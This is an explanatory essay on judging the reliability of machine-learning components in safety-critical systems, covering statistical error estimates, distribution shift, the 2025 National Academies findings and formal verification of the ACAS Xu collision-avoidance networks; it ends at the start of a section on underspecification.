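# Machine-learning models as engineered products and as statistical estimates: what each view means for reliability in safety-critical use

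## Two ways of treating a trained model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an answer, such as the label "pedestrian". Its behaviour comes more from examples than from written rules. In supervised learning, the usual approach, developers collect inputs and their correct answers, called labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's answers are close to the labels. A large image model can have billions of parameters. The trained model is a function f that returns an answer f(x) for any input x, including inputs unlike any of the examples.

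Companies and researchers now put such functions into safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage property. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, includes medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles and avionics as examples. Someone has to decide whether each model is reliable enough for its job.

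The statistical view treats a trained model as an estimate made from a sample, with an error rate that holds only for a stated population of inputs. The engineering view treats it as a built component that somebody accepts or rejects depending on whether it meets stated requirements. Most teams draw on both views, but a statistician will want to know how often the model errs on a given kind of input, while a safety engineer will start with how those errors affect people.

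### The statistical view

The theory begins with a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct answers. P describes how often each input turns up in the world and which answer goes with it. Nobody knows P. A loss function L scores each answer, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the true risk,

R(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)],

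which is the average loss over everything that P could produce. With the 0-or-1 loss it is simply the model's error rate on P.

As Varshney explains in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the training algorithm minimises the average loss over m training examples, (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), in place of the true risk. For a suitably limited family of models, this average approaches the true risk as m grows. With a finite m, it tends to underestimate the risk, because the algorithm chose the parameters to do well on those examples. Developers therefore hold out a test set of labelled examples, which they use only to estimate the error rate. MLweb's online textbook chapter *Estimating the risk with a test sample* attributes the reliability of this estimate to the independence of the training and test samples.

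The estimate comes with a margin of error. If a model makes k errors on n independent test examples, k follows a binomial distribution, which Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, approximates by a normal distribution once n reaches 30. With p = k/n, the 95% confidence interval is then

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A detector that makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images has an estimated error rate of 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the developers repeatedly drew new test sets from the same distribution, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true error rate. The formula for this interval is unreliable when there are very few errors, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. Claims about very rare failures need a different calculation and an enormous number of failure-free trials.

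Testing on held-out data is powerful for how little it requires. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals, applies equally to a decision tree and a billion-parameter network, and can estimate an error rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points using 10,000 examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes scores on shared held-out data as the field's dominant way of evaluating models, to the point that a new algorithm needs little justification beyond a better score.

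The statistical view relies on the assumption that training, test and deployment inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Independence can fail inside the laboratory. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes competitors who submit a model, read its held-out score and adjust the model in response. The adjusted model depends on the held-out data, so its public score can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. Ten thousand consecutive video frames also carry far less information than ten thousand unrelated photographs, though the formula gives both the same interval. In a closed loop, successive inputs are not independent because the model's outputs change the inputs it receives next. For example, a steering model's last decision determines what the camera points at now.

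Even where the assumption holds, a low average loss may be the wrong goal. Varshney points out that some regions of the input space are so improbable that the training sample contains nothing from them. The model's answers there depend on the learning method's built-in biases. Any real deployment is also a finite sample, so its error rate can differ from the long-run average. A clinic that uses a model with a true error rate of 1% on twenty patients will record either no errors or an error rate of at least 5%, and the long-run average does not reduce the harm to a patient affected by an error. Varshney concludes that minimising average loss suits high-volume, low-stakes uses, such as choosing the top news story on a web page, but leaves out much of what safety requires in medical diagnosis.

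Leo Breiman's well-known "two cultures" both belong to the statistical view. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, separated statisticians who assume a model of how nature generates the data from those who treat nature as a black box and look only for a function that predicts well. He put the first group at 98% of the profession and argued for judging models by their accuracy on test data. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objected that this criterion assumes the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. Kass found this assumption reasonable in many technological and business settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. Safety-critical use is technological, but whether its new data are equivalent to the test data is an open question.

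### The engineering view

In safety engineering, "risk" refers to harm, not to R(f). The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when that risk is below a tolerable level, which society sets and which varies with context. The same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service. An ordinary loss function represents neither harm nor a tolerable level of risk, and the 0-or-1 loss assigns the same loss to missing a pedestrian as to missing a litter bin.

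Suppose engineers are setting up a robot arm to run beside factory workers. They begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the arm could hurt someone, such as by striking a worker who leans in to clear a jam. Next, in a risk assessment, they estimate how likely and how severe each of these is. They then choose mitigations, such as a camera that stops the arm when a person comes close, and write them as numerical safety requirements. From the requirement on the whole system, they derive one for each component, including the learned model that finds people in the camera image. After that, they design, build and test the system, then maintain and monitor it for as long as the arm is in service. Some industries add certification by an outside body.

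Engineers often draw this sequence as a V and call it the V-model. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts. The parts are built at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through tests of components, assembled subsystems and the complete system. Each test on the right checks the work against the document at the same height on the left. Much of the work comes before construction because an error in the requirements is much easier to correct on paper than after the product exists.

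The right arm contains two kinds of check: verification, which checks that a component meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that the system does what its users need in its real setting. The factory's person detector might pass verification by meeting its stated detection rate, but the installation might still fail validation because coats hung on the safety rail stop the machine forty times a shift and workers end up taping over the camera.

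An assurance level specifies how much rigour a system requires, based on how bad a failure would be. One widely used scale has four safety integrity levels. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights at a junction might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous tests and stricter limits on design and operation.

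The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that no guarantee holds once the system leaves this domain, and that it is hard to recognise when this happens in a complex environment. Designers therefore add runtime monitors, separate checks that watch a model in use and flag inputs or outputs on which it should not be trusted. Monitors also make errors. For example, a driver-assistance system for daytime motorways in good weather can get its position from satellites, but it may need a learned vision component to recognise fog,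 and that component will sometimes be wrong.

Commercial aviation's impressive safety record supports the engineering view. The National Academies cite a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could fly once a day for about 25,000 years before expecting a fatal accident. However, the systems behind that record are built mostly from components with written specifications, so it remains unclear how far the same discipline can make learned components reliable.

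In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, says that machine-learning researchers have focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers have focused on the worst case, particularly in high-risk areas. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that safety engineers design by restricting the domain until they reach the required safety, while machine-learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

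### The data set as specification and as sample

A conventional component has a written specification. If a pressure valve must open above 8 bar, a tester can raise the pressure to 8.1 bar and see whether it opens. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a pedestrian, which is why engineers use machine learning for this task. The National Academies therefore describe the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples, and Hodge and colleagues call training data an encoding of the requirements.

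The same data set is also a statistical sample of inputs, and the two uses have different requirements. A specification should cover every situation that matters, especially the rare and dangerous ones, while a sample should contain each situation as often as it occurs in use. If a third of a road data set shows children running into the street at dusk, it trains the model well but gives a very unrepresentative error rate. A random sample of motorway driving gives a representative error rate for motorway driving but may contain no such children.

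A data set is also an incomplete specification. It gives the right answer for only a finite number of inputs, and the answers for all others rely on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar answers. Similarity is hard to define for images, because nearly every photograph is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. According to Frueh, Dietterich adds that many training sets are by-products of ordinary business, collected without regard to where the model will be used.

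Hodge and colleagues separate the possible gaps with the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, and no one promised that the reader would handle it.
- A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set holds too few pictures of it for the model to learn.
- Another European sign may have plenty of pictures and still go unlearned, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score.

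If a held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, errors on the unlearned sign will show up in the score only if that sign is common enough. Errors on the rare sign will barely change the score, and the test set can't measure performance on Chinese signs because it contains none.

A data set can also specify something that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Nothing in its training images ruled that solution out, and the classifier would have scored well on a held-out set in which the bears also appeared in snow. A stress test, which uses inputs chosen to probe one property instead of inputs drawn like the training data, can expose the problem. For this classifier, the inputs would be bears on grass and dogs in snow. The result would be good evidence of whether the classifier meets the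 requirement its makers had in mind, but it would not measure the average error rate in use.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, treats this problem as part of a wider gap between the function people intend and the function they manage to specify. The gap grows as the surroundings become more complex and as people hand over more judgement to the machine. It also exists in hand-written software, but it is harder to find in learned components because there is no document to check for omissions.

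### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the development data and the data in use, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and answers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies the forms of shift by factoring the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. A shift can change one factor without changing the other factor in the same product.

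- **Covariate shift**: the inputs P(x) change and the correct answer for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
- **Label shift**: the frequency of each answer P(y) changes, and inputs with a given answer look as they did before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) offers a disease that becomes more or less common while infected people keep the same symptoms.
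- **Concept shift**, or concept drift: the relation P(y|x) changes, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. In an example from the same paper, whether an article is local or world news depends on where the newspaper is.

Definitions of these terms vary. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift, and *Drift Happens* (2026) defines concept drift without requiring the inputs to stay the same. Real changes also mix the kinds of shift. For example, a car designed for American roads and shipped to Britain encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts.

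These shifts need different remedies. Under covariate shift, developers who know the new mix of inputs can reweight the training or test examples to match it. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that under label shift, developers who know the new label frequencies can use Bayes' theorem to correct the model's probabilities. For example, if a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 50% chance of infection where 10% of people are infected, the same patient has about an 8% chance where only 1% are. Neither correction works under concept shift, because the old labels are now wrong by an unknown amount and someone has to collect new ones.

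All of this assumes that someone has noticed the shift. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well on data from its own hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. The model's score on held-out data from the first hospital did not reveal this drop.

The detector with 100 errors on 10,000 images shows how misleading a correct interval can be. Suppose 90% of its test images were taken during the day and 10% at night.

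| Test images | Number | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.35% to 0.65% |
| Night | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 4.1% to 6.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A customer installs the detector where half of the use is at night. The operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in actual use, is now 50% day and 50% night. The expected error rate is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3.0%, three times the advertised figure and well outside the interval. The model has not changed, and the interval was correct for its population, in which one image in ten was taken at night. In general, if a share q of use is at night, the error rate is 0.5% + q × 5%. It can therefore range from 0.5% to 5.5%, and the test set's 1.0% applies only when q is 10%.

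As the table also shows, reweighting the same 10,000 images to an even mix of day and night gives 3.0%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 3.7%. The interval is much wider than before because half of the estimate now depends on only 1,000 night images. This correction is possible only because someone recorded the time of day. If the extra errors had come from dirt on the lens, which no one had logged, only the overall figure of 1.0% would have been available.

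A safety engineer would treat the same detector differently, perhaps by restricting its operational design domain to daylight, where the error rate is 0.5%, or by writing a separate requirement for night, which the detector would fail. Both measures depend on someone having identified darkness as a relevant condition. The Fraunhofer paper describes a related limit on the use of confidence intervals in safety arguments. A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of observations. It does not cover uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete or whether the assumed structure of the problem is right, and the most extreme forms of that uncertainty can only be judged qualitatively.

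### The National Academies' findings of 2025

The National Academies report covers only physical systems, such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and describes practice as of the end of 2024. It found that learned components have significant error rates, both because sensors give an incomplete picture, as when one object hides another, and because the components are statistical by nature. It concluded that today's learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because the statistical assumptions behind them give rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee that a component will perform equally well in every condition it may encounter.

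The best accuracy the committee cited on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition benchmark, was 97.0%. It compared this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of 99.9999999%, or one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet scores count wrong labels per image, whereas safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a car that misreads one video frame has many more frames in which to correct the mistake. But the error rates differ by about seven orders of magnitude, so a gap would remain even after large adjustments, and the committee's practical conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods will not close the gap alone, so the rest of the system has to compensate for the component's errors, for example with radar and lidar (laser ranging) that still work when camera-based recognition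 fails.

Some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment. The clearest example is behind the testing of novelty detectors, which are meant to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. Developers can test a detector by leaving some kinds of object out of training and seeing whether it flags them. The measured rate is valid only if those objects are representative of the novelties the detector will later encounter, and the National Academies state that this cannot be tested in advance. Detectors for the edge of the operating domain have the same weakness. More test data of the same kind would narrow the interval around the measured rate but would not show whether the assumption holds.

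As a remedy, the committee proposes setting accuracy targets for each scenario instead of a single overall target. The designers first divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain with parked cars. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much training data to collect and which properties must vary within it. They run a trial collection to measure how accuracy improves with more data, then use that curve to set a target and estimate the cost of reaching it. The target is stricter where an error would do more harm, and the training algorithm penalises errors there more heavily. A separate team then verifies the component in each scenario, using data it has collected itself.

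This requirement comes from the engineering view but is expressed as error rates, as in the statistical view. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates in the scenarios, so it can never exceed the worst of them. If the detector's makers had required at most 1% by day and at most 1% by night, a detector that met both limits would have had an overall rate of at most 1%, however often it was used at night. With its 5.5% error rate, the detector as built would have failed this requirement before anyone installed it.

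The guarantee covers changes in how often the listed scenarios occur, but not a scenario missing from the catalogue, a change within a scenario (darker nights, a new type of headlight) or concept shift. The committee asks for an exhaustive catalogue, and concedes that the surroundings of a self-driving car are much less predictable than those of an industrial robot. Estimating an error rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 10,000 test images, so doing this for each of fifty scenarios takes half a million. The uncertainty figures that a component outputs with its answers would still need calibrating against an assumed deployment distribution, so this part of the scheme still relies on the i.i.d. assumption. The available methods also fell short of what the proposal requires, and the National Academies list learning algorithms and theory for scenario-based development among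 the research gaps.

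## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by mathematical proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to replace the collision-warning systems that large airliners carry today. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the positions and speeds of the drone (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

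The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. They computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that this table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

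Researchers at Stanford University therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. The result, described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), was 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading relative to the ownship, and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units, in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 parameters.

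### A learned component with a written specification

Unlike a pedestrian detector, ACAS Xu has a written specification, because the table gives the desired advisory for every encounter it lists. The inputs are few and bounded. The distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, the ownship's speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200. Pagetti (2023), in slides for the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, defines the operational design domain of ACAS Xu as a set of such ranges, so a few comparisons are enough to check whether an input lies inside it. The inputs are also physical quantities, so an engineer can write requirements about them, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, do not output clear of conflict".

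The usual statistical method is less relevant here because the table is a known, finite function, not a sample from an unknown population. Christensen and colleagues, working on the same family of systems, train and test on the complete table, with no held-out test set. They want the network to memorise the table, so overfitting does no harm.

However, the networks also accept every input between the table's grid points. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues argue that no such set of trials can rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous function. They set out to prove properties for all inputs in a region at once.

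### How Reluplex looks for a violation

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function max(0, b), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. If the sum b is positive, the unit is on and passes b along unchanged. If b is negative, the unit is off and passes along 0. Once someone fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can try them all. Reluplex avoids most of them as follows:

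1. The user states the opposite of the wanted property, for example "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and clear of conflict has the lowest score".
2. The program writes the network as linear equations. Each unit gets two variables, b for what it receives and f for what it passes on, with the condition f = max(0, b).
3. It sets the max conditions aside and uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to find values that satisfy the equations and the stated ranges.
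4. It then repairs units whose b and f do not match, and fixes any equation or range that a repair upsets.
5. Along the way it tightens the range of each variable. A unit whose b can no longer be negative must be on and needs no further attention.
6. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.

If the program finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they give an input that violates the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists, so the property is proved.

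A network with two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. It has one input x and one output y. The first unit receives b₁ = x, the second receives b₂ = −x, and y is the sum of their outputs, f₁ + f₂. Katz and colleagues use Reluplex to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y lies between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so y is too low and the solver raises it to 0.5. Now y no longer equals f₁ + f₂, so the solver raises f₁ to 0.5. The first unit's output no longer matches its input, b₁ = 0, so the solver raises b₁ to 0.5. That forces x = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.5. The second unit's input is negative, so its output f₂ = 0 is correct, and every condition holds. The solver has found x = 0.5, y = 0.5 without a split.

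Now suppose the requirement is that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The solver searches for a violation, y ≥ 1.5. Each f can be as large as 1, so the ranges alone would allow y to reach 2. The solver therefore considers separately the cases where the first unit is on and off. If it is on, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x ≤ 1. If it is off, f₁ = 0 and y = −x ≤ 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Tightening the ranges would have given the same result without a split. Since f₂ ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5 requires f₁ ≥ 0.5, so the first unit is on, the second is off, and y cannot exceed 1.

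Reluplex also needed few splits on the ACAS Xu networks, which made them manageable. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often fix all the others by tightening ranges. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, so Reluplex may be slow on other networks.

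### The results for ten properties

The main experiment covered ten properties. The times below are totals over the networks for which the solver reached an answer.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 |
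| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
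| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The two violations had different causes. Property 2 was a poor requirement. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can outweigh the "clear of conflict" advisory even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. Property 8 exposed a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Retraining changes the parameters, so any earlier proof about that network has to be run again.

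Property 3 shows how much a proof can add to random testing. It applies when the two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, both flying fast on nearly opposite headings, with one in a narrow cone ahead of the other. This region makes up about one part in 40 million of a network's input space by volume. The proof covers every point in it, whereas a test set of 1.5 million inputs drawn uniformly would probably contain none.

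The small regions are also a weakness. Forty of the 45 networks were checked against only the first four properties, so most of their behaviour remained unproved. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a more automatic way to choose regions. They grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories into clusters, then used Reluplex to check whether a network gives the same advisory throughout each cluster. They proved that the network gives no wrong advisory in 125 regions, and ruled out particular wrong advisories in another 52. For inputs outside the proved regions, they propose a runtime monitor that triggers a fail-safe action.

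### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single run of a network, which takes five numbers and produces one advisory. But collision avoidance is a closed loop. The drone turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the next advisory comes, possibly from a different network. A sequence of advisories that each look reasonable can still end in a collision. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that no one had yet proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

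In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the system was safe. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

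The researchers worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided the set of all near-collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and, for each piece, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible command. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on them to find which would have produced that command. They kept the matching states and repeated the step, second by second. If every sequence of states ends because no earlier state matches, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a sequence reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete flight from a legitimate start to a near-collision.

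The search usually found such flights in less than a minute, and they also ended in near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, a slow drone begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late. A longer detection range might fix that. In another, more worrying case, the drone is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to +180°, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

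The method proved the system with rounded inputs safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 3.7 million checks that took 32 minutes. It found a failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then measured how often random simulation would have found failures. Batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude produced an average of 17 failures. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. Across 150 million of these encounters, no failure involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

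These results are strong evidence against the prototype, but they do not give its accident rate. The sampling was uniform across the operating range, whereas real encounters cluster in some parts of it. An earlier simulation study, which sampled realistic manoeuvres and added sensor noise, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 10⁻⁴ per encounter. A regulator comparing the drone with and without the system still needs such an estimate, which depends on the operational profile. The tail-chase case shows that a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that would not have happened without it. The analysis also covered only the networks, so some of the failures may come from the policy in the table rather than from compressing it.

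*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, addresses the harder problem of proving closed-loop safety over unlimited time. Any such proof depends on a model of how the aircraft move, which can be supported by flight data but not proved mathematically.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers model a network as if it computed with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and round after nearly every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a proof. They worked with image classifiers and the verifier MIPVerify, which had certified that no small change to certain images could alter their labels.

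Researchers dimmed each certified image until the verifier would only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until rounding errors changed the label. They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method of computing image filters accounted for 32 of those successes. All five versions used identical parameters, so a proof about the parameters is incomplete without details of the software and hardware that will run the network.

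Dimmed images are artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images. Reluplex has the same gap in principle. It also computes in floating point, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that this raises confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer.

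The practical danger for a drone is probably small, because Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs on which two answers were almost tied, and ordinary sensor readings will rarely produce one. But this is a statistical argument about how often such inputs occur, the kind of argument that the proof was meant to replace. Jia and Rinard suggest verifiers that allow for the worst possible rounding, or networks restricted to numbers coarse enough for a computer to handle exactly. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem because it runs the network itself instead of reasoning about its equations.

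### Keeping part of the table

An engineer can also design the system to handle the network's errors. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed a hybrid that keeps the lookup table for situations where the network is not verified.

They divided the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give inside it is consistent with the table. As Christensen and colleagues describe the procedure, a fast approximate verifier handles most boxes, and Reluplex and another exact solver handle those it leaves undecided. The drone carries the table entries for any box that does not pass. In flight, a check module first determines whether the current input falls in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network.

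An unproved property in the Reluplex experiment left a gap in the safety argument, but an unproved box in the hybrid only takes up a few more bytes of memory. A poor network is therefore as safe as a good one but saves less space. The check module and the stored entries are also conventional software, which aviation authorities already know how to assess. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, organizes the supporting evidence as a safety case.

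The demonstration was limited to aircraft with no vertical separation and constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. The full five-input space would have about 37 billion. Checking agreement with the table verifies the hybrid but does not validate the table's policy. If that policy steers a drone into an intruder's path, the hybrid will reproduce the error. Its safety therefore depends on the separate work of designing, simulating and standardising the table.

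Christensen and colleagues published an open-source version in 2026 for two simplified systems related to ACAS X, one that issues turns and one that issues climbs and descents. They followed MLEAP, a European research project on approving learned components that had also used ACAS Xu, for the operating domain. They ran every network on every grid point, 53,792 points for each of 40 turn networks and about 4 million for each of nine climb networks, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right. With the stored corrections, the complete system was correct on 100% of the grid, and it was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs.

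That figure applies only to the grid points. The boxes in the earlier design cover the continuous space between them, but the 2026 sweep does not, so an aircraft at an intermediate distance gets an advisory that nobody has checked. Rounding each input to the nearest grid point before running the network would remove the gap. Bak and Tran recommend this to aid certification, and expect it usually to reduce performance slightly. The full ACAS X standards also cover state spaces up to 10,000 times larger than those of these simplified versions.

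### Larger networks and narrower properties

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, partly by approximating where possible. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) explain the trade-off in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*. An exact method may have to split at every unit, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of units. An approximate method avoids splitting by replacing the bent line of max(0, b) with a triangle that contains it. In the two-unit network, with x from −1 to 1, the upper edges of the triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, which proves without any splitting that y stays below 1.5. In deep networks, the approximation error can accumulate until the method can no longer prove a property that is true.

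The leading tools combine fast approximate bounds with splitting where the bounds are too loose. Their developers compare them every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, and also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. At least four teams entered their tools for the VGG-16 problems. The largest networks in the 2026 study of the hybrid design had seven hidden layers of 200 units, or about a quarter of a million parameters, and the study's method only needed to run them.

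Network size alone is a poor measure of progress, because the properties being proved differ. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can require a strong right turn whenever an intruder approaches closely from the left. An image classifier has no comparable specification, so the usual property is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most ε does not change the label. A proof of local robustness does not establish that the original label was right, and it covers only that image and those small changes to it.

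Researchers describe a whole classifier by the share of test images for which they can prove robustness. For the two networks that Jia and Rinard attacked, that share was 94.63% on handwritten digits and 44.73% on small colour photographs, with a different permitted pixel change for each. Each certificate is a mathematical claim about one image, but the percentages are estimates from a sample and depend on the i.i.d. assumption like any other test score. NNV, a 2025 entrant from Vanderbilt University, also offers a method for larger networks based on conformal prediction, which sets its bounds from sampled data. Kaulen and colleagues note that this method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

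## Google's experiments on models with equal test scores and unequal behaviour

The lookup table behind ACAS Xu gave engineers a right answer for every encounter it listed. Developers of a model that reads medical scans have no such table, so they usually accept the model based on its score on held-out data. Part of the model's behaviour then depends on chance. A number called the random seed typically determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. A developer who trains again with a new seed gets a different model with nearly the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether such models behave alike on inputs unlike the test set. Most of the team worked at Google, and some of the models were designed for clinical use.

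### Underspecification

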